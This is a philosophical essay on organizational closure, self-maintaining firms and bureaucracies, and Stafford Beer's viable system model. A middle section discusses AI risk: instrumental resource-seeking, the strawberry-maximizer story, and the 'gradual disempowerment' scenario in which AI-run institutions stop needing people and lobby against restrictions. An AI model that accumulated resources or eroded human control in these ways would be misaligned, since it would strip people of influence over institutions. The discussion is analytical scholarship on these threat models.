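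Michael Faraday's nineteenth-century lectures on the candle suggest how two constraints might depend on each other. The flame's heat draws air up past the candle, and this current cools the outer edge of the wax while the middle melts. This helps the edge stay solid and form a cup that holds the melted wax around the wick, where it burns and maintains the current. The cup and the current look like two such constraints, each doing a different job.

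But Faraday found this out by looking at candles. If he was right, closure is more common than Montévil and Mossio thought, which supports Garson's objection but doesn't make closure subjective. It would be subjective if two equally accurate descriptions of the same candle led to opposite conclusions about whether it has closure. That could happen, because the air in the current is always changing, and someone has to decide whether the current is steady enough to count as a structure. The answer may depend on the time scale, since Montévil and Mossio define constraints relative to one.

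Cusimano and Sterner also question the requirement that constraints depend on one another *directly*. Suppose an enzyme cannot work until a substance from outside the cell binds to it and changes its shape. The last step in making the enzyme effective comes from outside, so under this requirement the enzyme seems to have no function. But if indirect dependence is enough, remote features of the environment can acquire functions through long causal chains. A pump that an outside contractor has to calibrate raises the same difficulty.

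### How many closed systems are there in a water utility?

*Studying self-organisation across the biosphere with process-enablement graphs* includes a proof, relevant to both objections, that the smallest closed systems are loops of constraints. In the graph, each constraint is a point, with an arrow to every other constraint that it helps to produce or maintain. Any closed system contains a loop of these arrows, and a single loop is already closed.

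By this standard, the imagined water utility contains three of them:

- pump → households → billing office → repair crew → pump
- pump → households → billing office → parts factory → pump
- pump → households → billing office → training college → repair crew → pump

So even people who agree about every arrow could disagree about which closed system the pump belongs to. But there is only one largest closed system, which contains every part we can reach from the pump by following the arrows and from which we can also get back. Mathematicians call this a strongly connected component, and a given set of arrows divides the parts into such components in only one way.

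The analyst's choice is which dependences to draw as arrows. If even the slightest dependence counts, the pump's component may include most of the world economy. If only effects that appear within a week count, there may be no loop, because the utility can pay its fitters from savings for that long.

Ohmura, Carr and Kuniyoshi (2026), in *Closure of Self-Determining System Based on Causal and Constitutive Relations*, doubt that causal relations alone can determine a system's boundary. They add constitutive relations, in which some things make up another rather than cause it, and define the boundary by loops that contain both kinds of relation. For example, the pumps and staff might make up the utility's capacity to supply the town, and that capacity might affect whether the town renews its contract. This is a stricter test than a causal loop, but we would still have to decide which capacities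 to include.

### Closure as a model

In *Closure of Constraints as a Theoretical Model* (*Philosophy of Science*), Rider (2024) argues that Garson treats closure as the wrong kind of theory by looking for counterexamples, as one would with a definition. Rider thinks we should read closure as a general model, which scientists simplify on purpose and judge by how well it guides research. The biologist Richard Levins argued in 1966 that a model can't be fully general, realistic and precise at once. Closure is very general, so Rider is not surprised that it fits some odd cases.

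Rider gives the odd example of a nation whose members use radios to direct one another in building infrastructure. If communication broke down, they would put up faulty buildings. We wouldn't call these buildings cancerous, but Rider says this is no argument against using closure in a model of breast tissue to study how tumours form.

Garson had already replied to a similar objection, arguing that organizational theorists appeal to intuitions about flames and hurricanes when they decide what to exclude, so they can hardly complain when he appeals to intuitions about panic. His reply works against anyone who offers closure as a definition of function, but it doesn't show that closure is useless to a cancer researcher.

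Rider's reading makes it easier to apply closure to a waterworks, but it doesn't help show that the pump has an intrinsic function. An engineer might use a closure model to predict how a budget cut would affect repairs, and the predictions might be good even if the model left out half the town. Rider accepts that someone who uses such a general model must also check how well it fits the real system, and whether the pump has an intrinsic function would depend on the result.

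### Pilots, passengers and mousetraps

Kroes, Franssen and colleagues (2004), in *Treating socio-technical systems as engineering systems*, propose that an engineered system includes whatever is both necessary for its intended function and open to design. Their main example is civil aviation, which needs aircraft, pilots, air-traffic controllers and maintenance staff, as well as training programmes, licensing bodies, insurance companies and laws. People can design these institutions and train the staff, so all of them belong to the system. The weather also affects flights, but nobody designs it, so by this rule it is outside the system. Kroes and colleagues doubt that the hardware alone would be a system, since it is hard to say what technical relation connects a runway to a booking system.

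A socio-technical system includes people in some roles but not others. Someone who drives their own car is part of the transport system as a driver but not as a user. An autopilot can replace a pilot, but replacing the passengers with "auto-passengers" would be absurd, because the system exists to take people somewhere.

The organizational account could include the passengers, because their fares help pay to maintain the aircraft. Kroes and colleagues leave passengers out because their account starts from a system's intended function and doesn't count the people who give the system its purpose as parts of it. They admit that this starting point works poorly for large systems. An airline and the people who live beside the runway may disagree about what an airport is for, and neither can impose its view on everyone else. The staff also keep redesigning the system from within. The organizational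 account has the advantage of tracing what maintains what, which doesn't require people to agree on a purpose first.

Krohs (2008), in *Co-Designing Social Systems by Designing Technical Artifacts*, argues that a machine has a function only within a larger system. A mousetrap, for example, has the function of catching mice only within a system in which somebody may use it for that. A trap that doesn't work has only an intended function, which for Krohs is not a function, just as a forged coin is not money.

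Krohs defines a function as a component's contribution to a capacity of a system that realizes a design. Here, a design fixes which types of component go where. An engineer's plan may specify a brass screw of a certain size, and the plan for a coal mine specifies certain machines and workers with certain qualifications. Genes can also fix types, so an organism has a design without a designer, whereas ripples in sand have no design, however orderly they look.

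Krohs's definition doesn't require the system to maintain its parts. If a mine ran at a loss until it shut down, its machines would still have had functions. The definition therefore supports the claim that a pump's function depends on a wider system, but not the claim that this system has to be organizationally closed.

Krohs also warns that a function at one level need not carry over to the next. Our excretory organs are not the excretory organs of society, though they may contribute to farming by providing fertilizer. Whole societies are only partly designed, so machines play many roles in them that no design determines. Airbus designed the A380 to carry large numbers of people on a limited number of routes, but Krohs expected it also to lead to longer runways and protests against them. He doesn't count such unplanned roles as functions. An organizational theorist would ask whether they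 helped keep the aircraft flying.

### How to test for a boundary

*A Matter of Time* treats closure as a hypothesis to test. Researchers first state what they want to explain, over what period, and where they think the boundary lies. They then disturb some of the supposed constraints and observe what happens to the others, so their choice of question doesn't determine the result.

One way to locate a system's boundary is to measure how strongly its parts depend on one another. The economist Herbert Simon suggested in 1962 that the parts of many complex systems interact much more strongly with one another than with anything outside. A repair crew that earns its whole income from a utility is closely bound to it, but a manufacturer that sells the utility one in a thousand of its pumps is not. If dependence drops sharply at some point, we have good reason to put the boundary there, but if it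 fades gradually from the crew to the manufacturer's own suppliers, any boundary will be partly a convention.

Researchers can also look at what collapses when a part is missing. They have to check for dependence in both directions, because a utility, for example, depends on its river but the river does not depend on the utility. They also have to wait long enough for the effects to appear. When water workers in England and Wales went on strike for about a month in early 1983, millions of people had to boil their water, but most homes still had a supply. Closing a training college might make no difference for years.

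*A Matter of Time* warns that a single intervention may have several effects at once. A strike, for instance, might stop both billing and repairs, so it would be hard to tell which stoppage mattered. A recession could harm both the households and the utility even if neither depended on the other.

Whether something is fully part of a system depends less on how hard it is to replace than on where its replacement comes from and whether it could survive elsewhere. The body replaces its red blood cells every few months, but they are still parts of it, because bone marrow makes the new ones and a red cell can't live by itself. A utility may have to recruit its fitters from another town, and a fitter who leaves can usually find other work, so by this test most fitters are less fully parts of a utility than red cells are of a body. A utility that trains its own staff would have a clearer boundary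 than one that hires contractors for everything.

### Parts, users and beneficiaries

If a utility passes these tests, the fitters have a function in it, and so do the households, because their payments help to maintain the pump. Both groups also benefit, since the fitters receive wages and the households water. Cuciniello (2026), in *What teleology (if any) does the Organisational Approach naturalise?*, quotes Kant's view that in an organism "everything is a purpose and reciprocally also a means". In a footnote, Kant extended this to the state and said that each member should be an end as well as a means.

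Closure guarantees much less than Kant wanted, because it requires the system to maintain households only well enough for them to keep paying. In Flint, residents went on receiving bills while there was lead in their water. A utility can therefore meet its own needs, at least for a while, and still harm the people it is supposed to serve. To know whether people benefit from it, we have to look separately at their health and their bills.

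Having a function also doesn't turn a person into a mere component. Krohs points out that people fill positions of a fixed type but also take on tasks of their own choosing. A fitter has a function only in their work for the utility. A fitter who resigns may cause the utility trouble, but isn't malfunctioning as a person. Haff overlooks this in describing people who are too ill to work as broken parts. The description may be accurate about their contribution to the technosphere, but we can't infer from it what anyone owes them.

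The pump can have an intrinsic function in the utility and an extrinsic one for the households, just as a dairy cow's heart keeps the cow alive while the cow serves the farmer. Even if we draw the utility's boundary to include the households, they are still outside the pump, so the pump remains their instrument.

A water meter can have one of the two functions without the other. It helps keep the utility in business by measuring what each household owes, so it has an intrinsic function if the utility is organizationally closed. But a household that would pay less without a meter might prefer it to break.

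### Whether the whole has interests

On what Cuciniello calls the minimal version of the organizational account, to be purposive is to maintain a stable organization. An organizationally closed water utility's own end would then be to continue, and supplying clean water would be only a means to that end. The claim that continuing is *good* for the utility goes further.

McLaughlin thinks any self-reproducing system has a good. Garson objects that McLaughlin never properly explains what it is to have a good, and suspects that no purely scientific explanation is possible. This is a serious problem if "good" means something we have reason to promote. If it means only that some events help the system survive, a utility can have a good, but so can a tumour. Garson accepts that a tumour's parts have functions, but surgeons give no weight to the tumour's survival when they treat the patient.

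The philosopher John Searle argued that even a heart has a function only because we value life and survival. Weber replies in *How Objective Are Biological Functions?* that a claim about function relates a part's activity to a goal state, such as survival. Whether the heart's pumping contributes to survival is a matter of fact that doesn't depend on our values, though our values may explain why biologists look for such facts.

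Weber's reply also works for the pump, but it leaves open which goal state should matter to us. The pump contributes separately to the utility's survival and to the residents' health. Suppose a town could get cleaner water by closing its utility and connecting to a neighbour's. The old pumps would lose their intrinsic function, and the fitters might lose their jobs. The town would have to consider the fitters, who can be worse off in ways that matter to them. The fact that the utility maintained itself would not be enough to show that the town must consider the utility as well.

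## Firms and bureaucracies as self-maintaining systems

The water utility in these examples is imaginary, but companies and government offices have existed for centuries, and some have replaced all their staff and equipment several times. They are therefore good cases for examining whether a system of people, rules and machines can maintain itself, or whether people just maintain it for their own reasons, as the owner of an air conditioner does.

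### How an organization outlasts its members

Companies hire people to fill roles. When a fitter retires, a utility advertises for another, and the duties and pay stay much the same. In *Dude, you broke the future!*, the science-fiction writer Charles Stross (2018) compares employees to the cells of a body, because a company can replace anyone who stops doing their job. Unlike a body, a company doesn't produce the replacements itself.

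When people leave an organization, its written procedures preserve some of what they knew. Kuipers (2012), in *An existing, ecologically-successful genus of collectively intelligent artificial creatures*, argues that corporations are artificial agents, but he thinks most of a corporation's knowledge is in its members' minds and skills rather than in its files. In the 2000s, the US government had trouble making more of a secret material for nuclear warheads, code-named Fogbank, because it had kept few records of how its factory made the material in the 1980s and almost all the staff who knew had left.

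A company can also keep some of its profits to pay for repairs and get through bad years. Kuipers points out that its survival therefore depends on persuading shareholders to leave their share of the value in the company. He thinks a mass sale of shares would threaten the company. Such a sale wouldn't take money out of the company, but it could lower the share price, which would make a takeover easier.

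Legal personality allows a company to own property and sign contracts in its own name. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability, notes that a corporation remains the same legal entity even if every part of it changes. A utility's contract with a pump manufacturer therefore outlasts the manager who signed it. *From Slaves to Synths* (2026) describes a long dispute about whether a corporation is only a legal fiction or develops interests and an identity of its own. The organizational account can leave this question open, because courts enforce the contract either way. The courts would still operate without any particular company, so they are an external condition for that company, as the river is for a utility.

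Lobbying can change this relationship. Stross describes how the car industry benefits from jaywalking laws and from towns designed for drivers, and how companies spend money to get laws that suit them. If a law survives because the companies that benefit from it defend it, the law and the companies help maintain each other, much as the pine forest influences the fires that preserve it.

### Whose reasons keep a company going

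The people who maintain a company have their own reasons for doing so. A fitter may want wages, a manager a promotion and a shareholder a dividend. But the company helps to maintain these reasons, so they don't show that people maintain it from outside. Most fitters, for example, would stop working for a utility that stopped paying them.

A newspaper that loses money every year and survives only because a rich owner enjoys owning it does not maintain itself. It depends on the owner, whose money comes from elsewhere and who doesn't depend on it. A profitable newspaper might look the same from outside, but its journalism attracts the readers and advertisers who pay for it. Its owners could still decide to close it, whereas the cells of a body can't make such a decision about the body.

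Kuipers thinks a large corporation is a different agent from even its most powerful member. His example is Apple, which forced out its co-founder Steve Jobs in 1985. He accepts that we could describe this as a political struggle among senior managers, but he thinks corporations also make decisions through such struggles, much as competing signals between neurons determine what a brain does. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (2026) reports the similar view that a corporation's internal decision structure makes it an agent in its own right. Jobs's removal shows that Apple was not simply his instrument, but it doesn't show that Apple had an aim that none of its directors had.

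### Why bureaucracies are hard to remove

The sociologist Max Weber thought that an established bureaucracy was among the hardest social structures to destroy. Officials have training and files that nobody else has, so neither rulers nor citizens can easily do without them. Each official also does only a small part of the work and depends on a salary, so no single official can stop or redirect the whole organization. Weber observed that an invading army usually keeps a country's officials and replaces only the people at the top.

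His explanation partly supports both sides. Salaries and files help keep the bureaucracy going from within, but it also survives because it is useful to whoever takes control of it, just as a new owner would keep a good pump.

The evidence on how long government agencies last is mixed. In 1976 the political scientist Herbert Kaufman reported that of 175 US federal agencies existing in 1923, 148 still existed in 1973. But Kaufman compared two dates, so he missed agencies created and abolished in between. In 2002 David Lewis found that 62% of the agencies created since 1946 no longer existed by 1997.

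An organization can also survive the loss of its original purpose. In 1938 President Franklin Roosevelt founded the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis, later called the March of Dimes, to fight polio. It paid for the development of Jonas Salk's vaccine, which a large trial showed to be effective in 1955. The foundation could have closed once polio was under control, but in 1958 it turned to birth defects, and later to premature birth. The sociologist David Sills, who had studied its volunteers, predicted in 1957 that it would find a new goal.

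Kroes and colleagues define a system by its intended function, so on their approach the foundation arguably became a different system in 1958. On the organizational account it could be the same one, because local chapters still raised money for the national office, which still supported the chapters. It would be unfair to count the foundation among the institutions Stafford Beer complained of, which exist mainly to keep themselves going, because many of its volunteers presumably wanted to help sick children, which they could do without working on polio.

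### How long companies last

In *The mortality of companies* (2015), Daepp, Hamilton and colleagues studied more than 25,000 companies that traded on North American stock markets between 1950 and 2009. They counted a company as born when it first reported sales in a commercial database and as dead when it stopped. Many companies were still alive in 2009, so the researchers used statistical methods that account for incomplete lifespans.

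They found that about half of the companies disappear within ten years or so, whatever their line of business. Different methods gave half-lives of between 7 and 12 years, and the lowest figure came from leaving out the companies that were still alive. More surprisingly, a company's risk of disappearing hardly depends on its age, apart from a slightly safer period in the first few years. The fraction of companies that survive for *t* years is therefore roughly

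S(t) = e^(−λt)

where λ is the yearly death rate. Radioactive atoms decay according to the same formula. People don't, because an adult's risk of dying doubles about every eight years.

A risk of failure that stays constant with age doesn't show that companies maintain themselves. We might expect it if they replaced worn-out parts so well that they didn't age, but we would also expect it of drinking glasses in a busy café, which don't maintain themselves and break by accident, whatever their age. A short life doesn't count against self-maintenance either, since a mayfly is organizationally closed.

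Mergers and acquisitions account for 45% of the company deaths, and bankruptcy and liquidation together for only 8%. After a merger, much of the old company may carry on under another name. For example, when the German company RWE bought Thames Water in about 2000, Thames Water left the London stock market but kept supplying water to Londoners. The data therefore measure how long a company stays separately listed on the stock market, which may be much shorter than the life of the pumps, staff and procedures that we would trace to find a closed system.

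At a death rate of 0.1 a year, about 4,500 out of 100 million companies would survive a hundred years and none would survive two hundred. Daepp and colleagues see a possible conflict with the many very old companies in Japan and Europe, but the result depends heavily on the rate. At 0.058, another of their estimates, about 300,000 would reach a hundred years and 900 would reach two hundred. Even the Japanese builder Kongo Gumi, reputedly founded in 578, went into liquidation in 2006, when another company bought its assets.

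### Markets and science

Companies come and go, but the market they trade in might still maintain itself. McQuade (2019), in *Organization, Anticipation, and Closure in Markets and Science*, applies Rosen's theory of organisms to markets and describes three processes:

1. Exchange: people trade goods according to their preferences, and prices emerge from their trades.
2. Entrepreneurship: people use these prices to plan what to make.
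3. Production: people carry out the plans, turning resources and existing goods into new goods.

The new goods then go on sale, which completes the loop. If O stands for goods, S for preferences, M for prices, C for plans and R for resources, the three processes are

- x: O, S → M
- e: M → C
- p: C, R, O → O

McQuade calls this process closure, because each process provides the conditions for another. He finds the same pattern in science. Researchers publish papers, other researchers review and cite them, and a body of accepted knowledge emerges. Scientists use it to form new hypotheses, which lead to more research and papers.

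McQuade acknowledges that the market isn't closed in Rosen's full sense. An organism makes the enzymes that do its work, but a market doesn't make its traders, who take part for their own purposes. He also takes property and contract law for granted. Process closure is therefore weaker than closure of constraints, and it wouldn't be enough to give a pump an intrinsic function. A price may still be a constraint, since it often stays much the same while a company draws up a plan. McQuade treats consumption as a side effect of the market process, but including it would bring the market closer to closure, because traders live on the goods they buy.

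### Corporations as slow AI

If companies help to maintain themselves, they may do so at the expense of the people they are supposed to serve. Stross calls corporations "very old, very slow AIs". He compares making money to breathing, because any company will go bust without it, whether it makes beer or sells insurance. He borrows the idea from writers on AI risk, who argue that machines with very different goals would all seek resources, because resources help with almost any goal. He thinks the car, oil, road-building and insurance industries together behave like such a machine, and that about one and a quarter million road deaths a year are a side effect.

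*Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* (Chiang, 2017) starts from Elon Musk's story of an AI that pursues strawberry picking so far that it covers the Earth with strawberry fields. Chiang thinks technologists find this believable because they are used to companies that pursue growth in the same way. He admits that corporations don't operate autonomously and that the people in charge could stop and think, but he says capitalism doesn't reward them for it.

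This suggests how a company could pursue a goal that nobody in it chose. If companies that neglect their profits tend to disappear, the survivors will seem to be trying to survive, whatever their managers want. Kuipers likewise argues that corporations have a survival drive because they evolve by natural selection.

However, the figures on mergers are evidence against a general drive to survive, since directors often agree to sell a company that could have carried on. American law sometimes even requires directors to put the owners first. As Kuipers explains, a Delaware court ruled in 1986 that once a company's sale is inevitable, its board must get the best price for the shareholders. In such cases, the company's continued existence matters only as far as it serves particular people.

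Scott Alexander (2018), in *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers*, accepts that corporations, like the AIs in these stories, can pursue a narrow goal and ignore most of what people value. But he objects to Chiang's use of the comparison to dismiss fears about AI. Stars resemble fusion power plants, he points out, but this doesn't show that nobody will ever build one. He is right about AI, but his objection doesn't address Chiang's complaint about companies.

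The most important difference is that companies have run on human minds. They can combine many people's skills to design an airliner, which no single engineer could do. According to AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent*, they are superintelligent only in a limited sense, as groups that can outperform their members. But adding people helps less and less when a problem calls for one good idea. If the quality of people's ideas follows a bell curve and everyone thinks independently, the best of 100 ideas will be about 2.5 standard deviations above the average, and the best of 1,000 only about 3.2. Someone in the company also has to recognize the best idea, so the company can't follow a plan that is too clever for any of its managers to appreciate.

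People also limit what an organization does by refusing to carry it out. An official may overlook a minor offence, and soldiers may refuse to fire on a crowd. AI could remove both limits, and might let a company copy itself.

### When institutions no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control of their institutions without any AI system seizing power. The paper argues that institutions have served people fairly well for two reasons. People deliberately influence them, for instance by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. Institutions have also needed people's work, taxes and cooperation, so they couldn't neglect people entirely. In the United States, about 60% of national income goes to labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy.

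Governments that need skilled workers and willing soldiers have reason to provide schools and extend political rights. Kulveit and colleagues contrast these governments with rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue and can take less notice of their citizens. The researchers fear that AI could have a similar effect everywhere. Companies that replaced their workers with AI would outcompete those that didn't, and governments could then live on taxes on AI profits. The companies could also use their growing wealth to lobby against restrictions. Kulveit and colleagues expect a similar change in culture, because harmful ideas have so far tended to die out with the communities that adopted them, but AI systems could keep spreading such ideas.

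Suppose the imagined utility earned its income by supplying cooling water to data centres instead of serving households, and machines did the repairs. The loop could then close without households or fitters. The pump would keep its intrinsic function, but the utility would no longer need to keep anyone in the town alive. *Ascended Economy?* (2016) describes a similar scenario for automated corporations and compares it to a strategy game in which players mine resources to build weapons, then use the weapons to conquer territory with more resources.

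Some critics reply that people could live on income from shares, or that governments could tax AI companies and distribute the money. Kulveit and colleagues answer that redistribution would make people depend on a state that no longer depended on them. This is a reasonable worry, but it doesn't show that the state would stop paying, particularly if people kept the vote.

Others would leave the problem to future AI systems, which *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches* describes as a common response among AI safety researchers. But a system that reliably did what its owner wanted might make the problem worse if the owner were a company that wanted help with lobbying. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of notes on the paper *Gradual Disempowerment*, praises its point that culture has had to keep people economically productive, and therefore alive. In an online discussion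 of the paper, one reader asked for concrete scenarios and more historical examples.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity*, objects more broadly that Kulveit and colleagues describe a society sliding towards disaster without serious opposition. He thinks they include feedback that makes the process worse but none that slows it down. People act on what they expect, so they might organize against AI long before it makes them dispensable, while they can still strike or withhold taxes.

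This is a good objection to treating the outcome as inevitable. Kulveit and colleagues discuss strikes and protests, but mainly to explain how AI would weaken them. Norway is a useful example because it became rich from oil after the 1960s and remained a democracy that spends heavily on its citizens. It already had strong democratic institutions when the oil money arrived, though it also kept taxing its citizens and needing their work.

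## Stafford Beer's test of viability

A company's age doesn't show whether it maintains itself, so a better test would examine how an organization works now. The British management consultant Stafford Beer (1926–2002) spent thirty years developing such a test, the viable system model. He used "viable" to mean capable of independent existence. *The Viable System Model* (Beer, 1989) traces the idea to an army unit of 180 soldiers that he ran as a psychologist in the late 1940s. Twenty of the men were replaced every fortnight, so the whole unit could turn over in eighteen weeks, but visitors still found it extraordinary "as an organic whole".

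A viable system can exist independently only in certain surroundings. Human beings are viable even though an astronaut would die without a space suit, and a hospital can be viable even though it needs electricity and patients. Beer holds that every viable system, whether an organism, a firm or a state, has the same five subsystems, so we can test whether an organization is viable by looking for them.

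### Variety and Ashby's law

The subsystems deal with complexity. Beer measures complexity as variety, the number of states that someone can distinguish in a system. Three hospital beds, each free or occupied, have a variety of 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. Ashby's law of requisite variety limits how well a regulator with few responses can control a system with many disturbances.

Suppose twelve kinds of emergency can reach a small clinic, and any single response would lead to a different outcome for each. Staff who always respond in the same way will see twelve outcomes. With three responses they can at best reduce the outcomes to four, and to bring every patient to the same outcome, recovery, they need twelve. In general,

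V(outcomes) ≥ V(disturbances) / V(responses)

where V stands for variety. The assumption about single responses matters. If one antibiotic cures five infections, the staff need only one response for all five.

Better labels don't help if the responses stay the same. Beer pointed out to Ashby, who was a psychiatrist, that psychiatry had a vast number of names for mental illnesses but only a handful of treatments. An organization has to reduce the variety it faces or increase its own. A triage nurse reduces the variety a hospital faces by sorting patients into a few groups. A written protocol increases the hospital's variety because it lets one specialist's knowledge guide a hundred nurses.

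In *Brain of the Firm*, Beer calculates how much variety even a small firm faces, using the example of a firm with 300 inputs and 300 outputs, each either on or off. The inputs can form 2³⁰⁰ patterns, and so can the outputs. A complete rule for running the firm assigns an output pattern to every input pattern, so choosing one such rule would take 300 × 2³⁰⁰ yes-or-no decisions, or more than 10⁹². Using a physical limit on computation proposed by Hans Bremermann, Beer estimates that a perfect computer with the mass of the Earth, running for the planet's whole history, could process only about 10⁹² bits.

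He concludes that no firm can find the best possible way to run itself, because nobody could examine all the alternatives. This goes too far, since route-planning software finds the shortest route without examining every route. But a head office certainly can't plan in advance for every combination of events, so it has to leave much of the control to the people on the spot.

### From operations to policy

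Beer introduces the subsystems in a recorded lecture, also called *The Viable System Model*, from the tape set *The Falcondale Collection*. He starts with an organization's basic work and asks what could still go wrong.

System One, operations, consists of the units that do what the organization exists to do. In a steel company, these might be the works that make steel and the mills that roll it. Their managers need freedom to solve local problems, but when they use it, they get in one another's way. A mill may want ten tonnes of steel every hour, while its supplier finds it easier to send all of it at once on Friday afternoon.

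System Two, coordination, damps these conflicts without giving orders. Beer's best example is a school timetable. It stops five hundred pupils from turning up at the same room, and he had never met a teacher who felt victimized by it.

System Three, control, views all the units together. It divides money and staff among them, and may close a profitable unit if the money would earn more elsewhere. Senior managers can't rely entirely on what the units report, so control also needs an audit channel, which Beer calls Three Star, to check the work directly.

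The systems described so far deal with what is happening inside the organization at present. System Four, intelligence, deals with the outside world and the future. Adding up the units' forecasts isn't enough for this, because each unit plans only for its own area. An insurance company's Canadian manager may think about opening an office in Saskatchewan, but has no reason to think about Borneo.

System Five, policy, decides what the organization is and balances present demands against future ones. Beer admits it is hard to say who belongs to it, because shareholders, employees and customers would give different answers to the question "What business are we in?"

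*Diagnosing the System*, Beer's 1985 handbook, includes charts for readers to photocopy and use on their own organizations. For a hospital, the results might look like this:

| Subsystem | Where to look in a hospital | Likely failure without it |
|---|---|---|
| Operations | Surgery, maternity and emergency departments | Nobody treats the patients |
| Coordination | Operating-theatre timetable, bed allocation | Two surgeons book the same theatre |
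| Control | Managers who divide staff and money among departments | One ward has idle nurses while another turns patients away |
| Audit | Unannounced ward visits, checks of drug stocks | Managers believe reports that are wrong |
| Intelligence | Staff who follow new treatments and changes in the local population | The hospital builds wards for patients it will soon treat at home |
| Policy | The board | Nobody can settle whether to spend money on this winter's patients or a new clinic |

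One failure can also lead to another. Beer observes that board members have often been promoted from control, and without an intelligence function they tend to go back to doing their old jobs whenever something goes wrong. A hospital board might then spend every meeting on this week's waiting times. Beer compares such an organization to a decerebrate cat, which still kicks when someone prods it but cannot plan.

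The test can be applied to Stafford Hospital in England, where some patients went without water or lay in soiled bedding between 2005 and 2009. The hospital had working departments and managers who cut costs, and the trust that ran it sought and gained a more independent legal status. Robert Francis, who led two inquiries, found that the board had concentrated on finances and targets and had not listened enough to patients and staff. In Beer's model, the worst failures were therefore in audit and policy.

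It is easy to find the missing subsystem after a scandal, but harder to say what would count against the model. If an organization survives without one of the subsystems, Beer can reply that it is barely viable and may not last much longer, as he says of many universities and hospitals. Because he gives no deadline, nobody can show this to be wrong. He lists dozens of applications, from bakeries to government departments, and reports that the biologist Richard Foss found the same pattern in cells and honeybee colonies. But in most of these cases someone fitted the model to a system, which doesn't show that organizations with all five subsystems outlast similar ones missing any of them.

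### Systems inside systems

A surgical department has its own operations, timetable and plans. It belongs to a hospital, which is part of a health service. Beer calls this nesting "recursion". His book *The Heart of Enterprise* (1979) gives the rule that "any viable system contains, and is contained in, a viable system".

Recursion explains why a unit's freedom has limits. In Beer's view, the larger system may restrict that freedom only as far as necessary to preserve the identity of the whole. He criticizes companies that promise complete independence to a firm they have just bought, because belonging to a larger system always takes away some of a unit's variety.

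The rule must have exceptions. Beer extends the series down to molecules and up to the universe, but a bacterium contains no smaller viable system, and it is hard to see what the universe would adapt to. The rule works better as advice to managers to look at the levels above and below their own.

Whether a system survives also depends on which level we choose. In 2014 the government dissolved the trust that ran Stafford Hospital, and another trust took over the building and most of the services under a new name. One viable system ended and, arguably, a smaller one inside it carried on. Beer accepts that the boundaries are arbitrary and that every viable system belongs to many larger systems at once. A consultant can choose the level the client is worried about, but an intrinsic function can't depend on such a choice.

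Recursion also requires each element of operations to be a viable system itself. An ordinary pump isn't one, so in a waterworks it would belong to the process managed by a viable unit, such as a pumping station with its staff.

### Institutions that produce themselves

Beer went further in his preface to Maturana and Varela's essay on autopoiesis. He argued that any cohesive social institution is autopoietic because it survives, meets their criteria and may change its whole appearance and apparent purpose as it does so. He was prepared to accept that a hospital is alive if that followed. He wrote that he had reread the essay solely to check institutions against its criteria, but the preface doesn't set out the check. Mingers went through the criteria one by one and reached a much less favourable result.

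Survival through change is, on its own, weak evidence that a system is autopoietic. Maturana and Varela (1980) argue in *Autopoiesis and Cognition* that a car is not autopoietic because its parts come from processes that don't depend on the car's operation. The same objection may apply to a hospital, since most of its scanners and many of its nurses also come from outside it.

Maturana and Varela's theory allows an autopoietic system to have allopoietic components, which produce something other than themselves, and a pump could be one. But this wouldn't give the pump an intrinsic function, since they regard purpose and function as part of an observer's description. Beer agreed, and welcomed autopoiesis partly because he thought it did away with purposes in nature. Anyone who uses his work to defend intrinsic functions has to disagree with him on this point.

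Beer did think that self-production could go wrong. In another lecture, *Syntegration*, he says that only operations should produce themselves, and that the other four subsystems should renew themselves only as far as operations require. He calls it pathological autopoiesis when a computer department or a maintenance department tries to become a viable system in its own right. His examples include temporary committees that never dissolve and civil servants who secure generous pensions while ministers come and go. For years he looked for the proper share of effort to spend on self-production, perhaps 17%, before deciding that no single figure could be right.

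Beer's test adds to the idea of closure. A waterworks needs a repair crew that keeps itself going, but the crew could also grow at the expense of the pumps. One sign would be a department that grows while the work it supports shrinks. In 1955 the historian C. Northcote Parkinson noted that the number of officials at the British Admiralty rose from 2,000 to 3,569 between 1914 and 1928, while the number of large warships in service fell from 62 to 20. These figures aren't conclusive, because the navy's equipment had also become more complicated.

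### Chile, 1971 to 1973

Beer's largest attempt to use the model was in Chile, where Salvador Allende's socialist government was taking over much of industry. In 1971 Fernando Flores, a young official at the state development corporation, invited Beer to help manage the state-run industries. The Open University's *Developing a VS method through the viable systems model and Viplan* quotes a Chilean colleague who recalls that Beer arrived with the manuscript of *Brain of the Firm*.

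The project, later known as Cybersyn, had four parts. A telex network connected factories with Santiago. A computer program compared production figures with the expected range and warned of unusual changes. The team also worked on a simulation of the economy and built a prototype operations room with seven chairs facing walls of screens. The design followed the principle of recursion. A factory that received a warning would have time to solve the problem itself before the warning went to the next level up.

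In October 1972 a strike by truck owners threatened supplies of food and fuel. Officials used the telex network, which carried about 2,000 messages a day, to learn where the shortages were and which trucks and roads they could still use. This helped the government survive the strike, though Allende also had to bring military officers into his cabinet to end it.

The strike showed that fast communication can help an economy cope with a sudden disturbance. It was a much weaker test of the viable system model, because the government relied mainly on the telexes, which would have been useful without any theory of five subsystems. The simulation remained experimental, and the operations room never came into regular use. The military coup of September 1973 ended the project before anyone could find out whether it made Chilean industry more viable.

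Beer had assumed that System Five was the president, but Allende told him it was the people. Nothing in the model could settle the matter, and Beer took the episode as an example of how observers read their own purposes into a system.

### Viability without closure

An organization passes Beer's test if it can control its work and adapt to change. It is organizationally closed only if it helps produce or maintain the parts that maintain it. Beer notes that an employee, unlike a liver, can resign, but he thinks this makes no difference to the system if someone else can do the job. He once saw a business fail because it lost a man responsible for 85% of its sales. The business needed a replacement to stay viable, but to judge whether it was closed, we would also have to ask whether it helped to train or support that person.

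A charity hospital could therefore be viable without being closed. Suppose a rich donor pays for everything, agencies supply the nurses, and outside firms repair the equipment. The hospital might have an excellent timetable, careful auditors and a board that plans for the donor's death. But nothing the hospital does maintains the donor's fortune, the agencies or the repair firms.

An organization can also be closed without being viable. A maker of buggy whips in 1900 might have used its income to pay craftsmen who repaired their own tools and trained their own apprentices. Its parts would have maintained one another until customers disappeared, but if nobody in the firm paid attention to motor cars, it lacked the intelligence function that viability requires.

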